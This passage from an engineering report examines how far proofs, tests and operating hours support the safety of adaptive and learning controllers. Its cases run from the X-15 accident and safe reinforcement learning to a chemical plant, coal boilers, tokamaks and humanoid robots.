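- Proving the property with some slack and claiming slightly less. This is appealing but gives no guarantee, because nobody has bounded the verifier's own error.
- Using exact arithmetic in the verifier. Its speed on networks is untested, and the network would also have to run exactly.
- Rounding every bound in the cautious direction. This is more practical, but the proof then applies only to a specified way of computing the network.
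- Restricting weights and signals to multiples of fixed steps that are large compared with the rounding error. Rounding the result to the nearest permitted value then removes the error completely.

For control programs, engineers can also allow for the error in the invariant set. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) calculates rounding bounds for the executable code and for the mathematical system used in the proof, then adjusts the set to allow for the larger one. For the plant in the worked example, the set |x| ≤ 0.05 is invariant under the disturbance alone. An additional error of up to 0.001 in u enlarges the set to |x| ≤ 0.0505.

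### Controllers that tune themselves

Long before neural networks became common, engineers were building adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters in use. An aircraft responds differently as its speed and altitude change, so an adaptive controller might outperform a fixed one.

The X-15, an American rocket plane, was one of the first aircraft with such a system. On 15 November 1967 the third X-15 went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. Its pilot, Michael Adams, died. The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017) describes how the adaptive system made the aircraft oscillate as it fell into denser air, until aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

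The adaptive system was not the only cause of the accident, which began with an electrical fault in an onboard experiment, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reproduces the conditions with a detailed model of the original controller and proposes a provably correct alternative. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, by Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), calls the accident the only one in aerospace flight to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

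NASA continued to use adaptive control. In the 2000s it flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that adjusted the controls in flight, and it has used ideas from the X-15 in the adaptive control of its Space Launch System rocket. But successful flights are limited evidence of safety, because the X-15's controller had also worked on earlier flights.

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had stability proofs for several adaptive methods. A simple method for the example plant, without the clip, is u = −kx with dk/dt = 10x². The gain k rises whenever x is not zero. If V = x² + (k − 2)²/10 and there is no disturbance, then dV/dt = −2x² for any k, so the state returns to zero and the gain settles.

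A steady disturbance of 0.1 undermines this. The state comes to rest at 0.1/(k − 1) instead of zero, so k never stops rising. Starting from 3, k reaches 16.2 after about 3.2 hours, and with the two lags of 0.1 seconds described above, the loop then becomes unstable. A three-hour test would end before this happened and would show the robot balancing better and better. If the actuator is clipped, the swings in x stay near 0.1, but the motor eventually alternates between full pushes in both directions. Without the clip, the swings grow without limit.

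Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues analysed this problem for a wide class of adaptive controllers in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983). The existing proofs assumed that the designer knew exactly how many stages of lag lay between the actuator and the measurement. No real plant satisfies this assumption, because every physical system has some additional fast dynamics.

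Rohrs and colleagues found that the adaptation mechanism could amplify a signal without limit. The mechanism multiplies the error by another signal from the loop, integrates the product and multiplies again. If both signals contain an oscillation of the same frequency, the output grows with time. Commands at certain frequencies can cause this, as can a persistent disturbance at any frequency, including a constant one. The growing gain then excites the dynamics that the model omits. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that nobody could use these algorithms with confidence in practice.

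When Rohrs and colleagues (1985) published the journal version, the editor noted that the paper had already caused years of discussion and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) describes how sobering lessons about stability and performance led researchers to design adaptive controllers with stability built in.

One result was bounded adaptation, which keeps the parameters within a fixed range. Limiting k to 10 would prevent the slow failure of the plant in the worked example. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that this kind of scheme is robust to unmodelled dynamics if the plant is linear, does not change over time and has measurable states.

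### Learning inside a certified region

Adaptive controllers adjust during normal operation. Reinforcement learning also requires trying unfamiliar actions, which is dangerous on an unstable plant. One solution is to experiment only where a proof guarantees that the machine can recover.

Suppose an engineer knows only that the example plant's motor strength b is between 0.5 and 1.5. The rule u = −3x is then certified for |x| below 0.5. To learn more about b, the computer can apply u = 1 at x = 0 for 0.1 seconds and measure how fast x changes. This is safe because even the strongest possible motor would move x only to 0.16. If the measured rate is 1.00 with an error of at most 0.05, b is at least 0.95, and the rule is certified for |x| below 0.95.

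*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) used experiments of this sort to enlarge the known region of attraction of a given controller. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, extended the approach to a controller that also improves. Their model has a known part and an unknown error, which they estimate with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction an error bar. The algorithm repeats these steps:

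1. It adjusts the controller to improve performance, with a penalty for violating the Lyapunov condition.
2. It finds the largest level set in which V falls even at the pessimistic end of the error bars. It checks a grid of states and adds a margin for the gaps between them.
3. Among the actions that keep the next state inside this set, it picks the one with the most uncertain outcome, tries it and updates the model.

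Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with a chosen probability, an idealised version of their algorithm never leaves the true region of attraction. The proof requires an initial controller that is stable in some small region, dynamics without sudden jumps, a fully measured state and a known bound on the size of the model error. Requiring a higher probability widens the error bars only slowly. The bound on the model error matters more, and someone has to supply it before any data are collected.

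A practical version was tested on a simulated pendulum with limited torque. The starting model had too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell.

This version set its error bars at two standard deviations, which is narrower than the theory requires. That gives high confidence that the bounds hold at each state separately, but not at all states at once. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies above the upper bound at about 2.3 per cent of states.

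The method also assumes that the plant doesn't change. In the theoretical version, new measurements can only narrow the error bars, so if a motor weakened later, the certified region would be too large. The assumption is a serious limitation for a machine in long service, because a changing plant is the main reason to want a controller that adapts.

### A new proof for each update

Another option is to let learning change anything and repeat the proof after every update. Proofs of the length reported so far can't keep up with a controller that changes at every step, ten times per second.

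| Plant | Time for proof | Control steps in that time | Updates per day if each needs a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 variables | 3.6 s | 36 | 24,000 |
| Quadrotor, 10 variables, contraction only | 644 s, including training | 6,440 | 134 |
| Cart-pole, 4 variables | 76,443 s | 764,430 | 1 |

Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the controller need not change in real time, since the machine can safely keep using an earlier certified version for as long as necessary while a computer elsewhere trains and checks the next one. For the cart-pole, this allows about one update a day. That rate may be enough to follow a gearbox that wears over months, but it is too slow for an aircraft that has just lost part of a wing.

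A faster controller is harder to verify with methods that follow the control loop step by step. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) explains that a higher control frequency means more steps to analyse for the same period of motion, and that a slower controller can be verified over more of the state space. But a slower controller also becomes unstable at a lower gain.

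Designers can avoid some of the repeated proofs. If one proof covers a range of parameters, as it does for gains between 2 and 10 in the worked plant, learning can change them freely within that range. Another approach uses the margin in the old proof. At x = 0.8 the controller pushes with −1 and needs only −0.9, so an update that changes the action there by less than 0.1 keeps the state within the limit. For a network, finding the largest change in action is a verification problem, but it involves only the old and new controllers, not the plant or the Lyapunov function.

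If the new version fails its check, the machine keeps the old one. This is safe only while the old proof still describes the plant. If the controller was retraining because a motor had fallen to half strength, the old version cannot enforce the limit of 0.8 either, and more retraining will not help until somebody repairs the motor.

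## Learning controllers in service and what protects them

Learning controllers already set valves in chemical plants, shape the plasma in fusion experiments and help humanoid robots keep their balance. The chemical companies say they made their controllers safe with simulators, trial periods and shutdown equipment, and they don't mention a stability proof. Most of the public evidence comes from the firms that built or bought the systems.

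### A distillation column in Japan

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, a reinforcement-learning program ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant continuously for 35 days. Yokogawa, which supplied the control system, and JSR, which owns the plant, announced the result together (Yokogawa 2022). The column heats two substances with similar boiling points to separate them. The program set valves directly. It had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification, use as much waste heat as possible, and cope with sudden changes in air temperature caused by rain and snow.

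Operators had been setting these valves by hand because PID and model-based control could not do the job. In Purdum's podcast *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa recalls that operators had to adjust them every 10 to 15 minutes.

The project took the two companies 18 months. They built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the controller on it. They then checked the controller against past operating records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and after that against live data, with veteran operators judging its instructions. They connected it to the valves only after these checks. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and its emergency shutoff equipment. The companies also planned what to do if the AI system malfunctioned.

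Gopalakrishnan describes the limits given to the program as "punishment", a penalty that grows as the program moves away from the desired outcome. A penalty can't guarantee that the program stays within a limit, so the interlocks and shutoff equipment have to enforce the limits.

After a maintenance shutdown the test resumed and ran for almost a year. In March 2023 the owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the program. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable operation while the outside temperature varied by about 40 degrees Celsius, and 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. The same control model stayed in use after engineers had modified the plant during the shutdown. That is a good sign, but the announcement doesn't describe the modifications, so nobody outside can tell how much the plant had changed. By December 2025, according to Gopalakrishnan, the customer had been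 running the system for close to three years. (The podcast transcript gives the customer another name, but the details match.)

All of these figures come from Yokogawa and its customer.

### What 840 hours can show

By the rule of three, 35 days (840 hours) without a dangerous failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of such failures is below 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour, or one in 280 hours. Even SIL 1 requires a rate about 360 times lower. The test also took place in midwinter, so it gave no evidence about summer.

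The longer run of three years, about 26,000 hours of continuous operation, lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or about one failure a year. That is still 11 times the maximum rate allowed for SIL 1.

None of this is an argument against the column's controller, because it performs no safety function. If it fails to control the level or the pressure, the interlocks and the emergency shutoff have to prevent harm, so they need the low failure rate. No one had shown that the operators' manual control met SIL 1 either. The bound is also only an upper limit, and the real failure rate may be far lower.

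The hours still matter for working out how often the shutdown equipment has to act. Based on the 840 hours alone, the controller might be causing as many as 31 emergencies a year. A shutdown system that fails once in 1,000 demands would then miss one about every 32 years. After three years without an emergency, the upper limit falls to one a year, and the same system would miss one every 1,000 years. The two announcements don't give the number of times an interlock or the shutoff acted, which would be more useful to an outside engineer than the savings in steam.

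If the planned response to a malfunction is to return control of the valves to the operators, protection also depends on having operators who can still do the work. JSR's production technology manager mentioned an ageing workforce and a shortage of replacements among the industry's reasons for trying new technology. After three years of watching a program make the adjustments, the remaining staff will have had little practice.

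### A gas plant and a brewery

In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learning programs jointly control the unit that uses a solvent called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa again trained the programs in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions would still apply. The company reports that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent and power use by about 5 per cent. It calls these results initial and says the installation is still under detailed evaluation.

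Gopalakrishnan also describes a trial at a Japanese brewery, where the program cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240. A mistake there would probably spoil a batch of beer, so it is easier to collect operating hours in a brewery than in a gas plant.

### Advice for boiler operators

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at four coal-fired power stations in China. It reads more than 700 sensors and recommends settings for 70 to 100 valves and other controls to burn the coal more completely. A screen shows the operators each control's current value with the recommended value below it. The operators decide what to change, and the program doesn't move any controls itself.

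The developers had no accurate simulator of a furnace and could not experiment on a real one, so they used one to two years of operating records. They first trained a network on these records to predict how the boiler responds, then trained the controller on a mixture of real records and predictions. To guard against wrong predictions, they added small random errors to the inputs and discarded any prediction whose output changed a lot. They also reduced the reward for combinations of state and action that were rare in the records. This keeps the recommendations close to what operators had done before, which is sensible when nobody knows how the boiler would behave otherwise.

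The training accounted for safety only by limiting the average penalty for violating load, pressure and temperature requirements, so the operators are an essential check.

The paper reports tests with different loads at two of the stations. Most lasted between an hour and an hour and a half, and one ran for about two hours. The peak gain in combustion efficiency over the starting value ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points across the tests. In one test, efficiency rose from 93.34 to 93.99 per cent. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a point saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year at a 600-megawatt unit. The long-run average gain may be smaller than these peaks, and the tests had no comparison period in which operators ignored the advice. The figures come from the developers, who also report that industry experts accepted the system at all four stations.

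The tests provide very little safety evidence. The published ones total at most about nine hours, which would support only a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure in three hours. They also tested the network and the operators together, so any bad recommendation that an operator refused would not appear in the results.

The display could also weaken the operator's check on the network. A recommended value appears in red when the present setting is far from the network's choice. If that choice is itself far from the correct setting, the red appears when the control is set correctly. With up to 100 controls on several screens, a busy operator may simply follow the colours. A second colour scale, computed without the network, would show how far each setting is from a safety limit and give the operator something to compare with the recommendations.

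Zhan and colleagues plan to retrain their model every few months, as the equipment wears. After each retraining, the operators have to judge the advice of a new model, and their experience with the old one may mislead them.

### Plasma in a magnetic field

A tokamak, a type of fusion experiment, holds a ring of plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons, inside a magnetic field. Physicists prefer a plasma with a tall cross-section because it performs better, but any slight movement of such a plasma up or down grows. Without active control, the plasma hits the wall within milliseconds.

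*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a single neural network that controlled the plasma in the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The network replaced the separate controllers that conventional designs use for the plasma's position, current and shape, and it set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. The team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, trained it entirely in simulation and froze its weights before use. In each experiment, a conventional controller created the plasma and handed control to the network at a set time. Across the experiments, the network held plasmas of several shapes, including two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

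This worked for a fast, unstable plant partly because physicists have good equations for how magnetic fields move a plasma. Failure on TCV also has minor consequences, because a plasma there lasts a few seconds at most and losing control ends the experiment. Collecting 840 hours from two-second plasmas would take 1.5 million of them, so failure-free time can't be the main evidence for such a machine.

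A follow-up by Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, improved the accuracy of the plasma shape by up to 65 per cent in simulation and cut training time to a third or less. Experiments on TCV supported the simulated results. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used a learned controller on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. A network estimates how likely the magnetic field is to tear soon, and the controller adjusts the heating power and plasma shape to keep that likelihood below a threshold. The learned controller chooses targets, and conventional control loops work out the coil currents.

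Fission plants are further behind, and the learned reactor controllers described earlier ran only on simulators.

### Humanoids at work

Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, carries plastic bins (totes) in warehouses and factories. The logistics company GXO signed a multi-year agreement to use it (Retail Technology Innovation Hub, *GXO Logistics lays claim to an industry first*). Digit had moved 100,000 totes for GXO by November 2025, according to Agility figures in Robotics & Automation News (2025).

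Digit's makers use learning for movement as well as for planning. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* describes combining traditional control, demonstrations by remote human operators, and reinforcement learning in simulation. NVIDIA, which makes the simulator, says Digit practised recovering from pushes and uneven ground over billions of simulated steps. Unlike the adviser in the coal plants, this kind of learned component acts directly on the machine, in this case on the robot's balance.

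Until now, barriers have protected people from humanoid robots. *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal report published in Mint, describes Agility's robots working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. A robot that falls inside the cage damages itself and the totes rather than injuring people.

Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde conçu pour travailler* reports the company's figure of more than 65,000 operating hours for the earlier models. If there had been no dangerous failure in that time, the rule of three would put the rate below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. But the figure comes without a count of falls, and a fall behind a barrier isn't dangerous. The hours therefore show little about the safety of the next model, which is meant to work next to people.

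Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms, about twice the average of the humanoids that the IEEE study group surveyed. Agility wants it to work without barriers. If somebody comes close, it is meant to go around them, stop or sit down, and a separate safety controller triggers the response. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* (2026) reports that general availability is expected by the end of 2027. Mint reports that the ISO committee plans to publish its standard for balancing robots by mid-2028, so the first customers may have to judge the robot without it.

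Even if the separate controller reliably decides when the robot should sit, the robot still relies on the same legs, and perhaps the same learned balance, to sit down. The sitting movement therefore needs its own evidence, for instance from thousands of test sittings with loads, pushes and weak motors.

Mint describes an 80-kilogram robot from another maker, the German company Neura Robotics. According to the company's founder, the robot tries to regain its balance and collapses onto itself if it can't. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robot's battery and electronics in a wheeled base so that it stays upright without power. The base can't handle stairs or rough ground, but it lets engineers use the safety methods that already work for robot arms.

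### Falls and blows

Makers of humanoid robots told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by these machines. They have an interest in saying so, and there is no public register of incidents to check their answer against. The public evidence is mostly video from shows and demonstrations.

Some of the videos show a loss of balance. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) reports that an H2-X, a new model from the Chinese company Unitree, stumbled in a side flip in October 2026 and lost part of a leg. In May a dancing robot in Shenzhen tripped over a step. Its balance control prevented a fall, but nothing kept the robot away from the step, and it fell there as it went on dancing.

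In other cases the robot kept its balance but hit somebody. In March, the same article says, a Unitree robot struck a boy in the face as it spun with its arms swinging. A control engineer could call that robot stable throughout, but it had no limit on its distance from people. A hand-held control is also a poor safeguard if the robot can reach it. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) reports that in September a humanoid kicked the remote control out of its developer's hand during a demonstration, and he dodged a second kick.

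It is hard to say how many of these cases involve learned control. Adevărul describes a robot in a Russian shop that made kicking movements towards a customer who had pushed it. The cause could have been its programming, its contact sensors or a person operating it remotely. ScienceAlert's *viral footage of robot headbutting woman raises safety questions* points out that users steer Unitree's H1 with a joystick, which makes it difficult to establish who or what caused an accident. In a more serious case, Landes reports in *The Steel-Door Warning* that a former safety chief is suing the robot maker Figure AI and alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. A recorder that stores sensor readings, commands and the software version would settle many questions about what caused such incidents.

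### What the plants have that robots lack

The table compares the reported hours. Every figure in the second column comes from a developer, a vendor or a customer, and the figures in the last column hold only if no dangerous failure occurred.

| System | Hours reported | Role of the learned part | Dangerous failures per hour, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation column, first test | 840 | Sets valves | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
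| Distillation column, close to three years | about 26,000 | Sets valves | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| DeepThermal, published tests | about 9 | Advises operators | 0.3, operators included |
| Digit, earlier models | over 65,000 | Helps to move and balance | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, behind barriers |

The robots have the longest record and the best bound, yet the column has the stronger safety argument.

The learned parts that act directly have narrow jobs. The column's program controls only that column, and TCV's network sets 19 voltages, so engineers can list each system's outputs and limit each one. DeepThermal has a much wider job, but its output goes to a person, not directly to the boiler.

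It also helps if operators have time to take over or if a good model of the system exists. Operators could run the column by hand with an adjustment every 10 to 15 minutes, and the coal plants' data arrive every 20 to 30 seconds. A tokamak plasma changes much too fast for a person to control, but its magnetic behaviour follows equations that a simulator can solve. A humanoid also falls too fast for a person to take over, and no simulator fully describes the floors, boxes and people its feet touch. Its working conditions also vary widely, since a warehouse robot can encounter almost anything on the floor.

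These systems differ most in how they shut down. The chemical plants have equipment that can stop the process whatever the learning program commands, and a plasma goes out by itself. Cutting the power to a humanoid without a cage is itself a hazard, because the robot can fall on people nearby. *Хуманоиден робот нападнал вработен за време на тестирање*, a report in the Macedonian newspaper Независен Весник, describes a video of a humanoid in a Chinese factory suddenly thrashing its arms and legs beside two workers. Somebody cut the power and it stopped. The robot was hanging from a crane, so it could not fall on them.
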